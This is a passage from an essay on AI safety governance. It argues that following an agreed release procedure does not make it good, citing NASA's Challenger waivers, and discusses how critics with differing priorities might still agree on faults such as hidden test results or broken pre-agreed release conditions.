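However, agreement on a standard doesn't make it good. NASA's staff agreed on how to grant a waiver, and many of their decisions before the Challenger disaster met that standard. We see the fault only when we ask whether the procedure served its purpose of keeping crews alive. An AI developer could likewise follow its release procedure exactly and still endanger the public. It could also avoid criticism by adopting a procedure that is easy to follow.

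In AI, people disagree about the purpose of safety practices as well as the procedure. Kroll and colleagues want developers to focus on present harms, whereas Navaie designed the code largely to address future catastrophes. If a developer moved half of its racial bias testers to testing for biological weapons risks, they would probably disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

A researcher in this position can look for faults that both views would recognise. If managers hid a test result, or released a model before the testers had reported, people worried about discrimination and people worried about weapons would both have reason to object. Calling the transfer of staff a mistake would still require judging which harm should take priority.

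Developers and their critics could also agree, before a test begins, which results would stop a release. If the developer then released the model anyway, people could see that it had broken the agreement without relying on a theory of catastrophe or justice. But people the developer had left out of the negotiations could still object to the whole arrangement.
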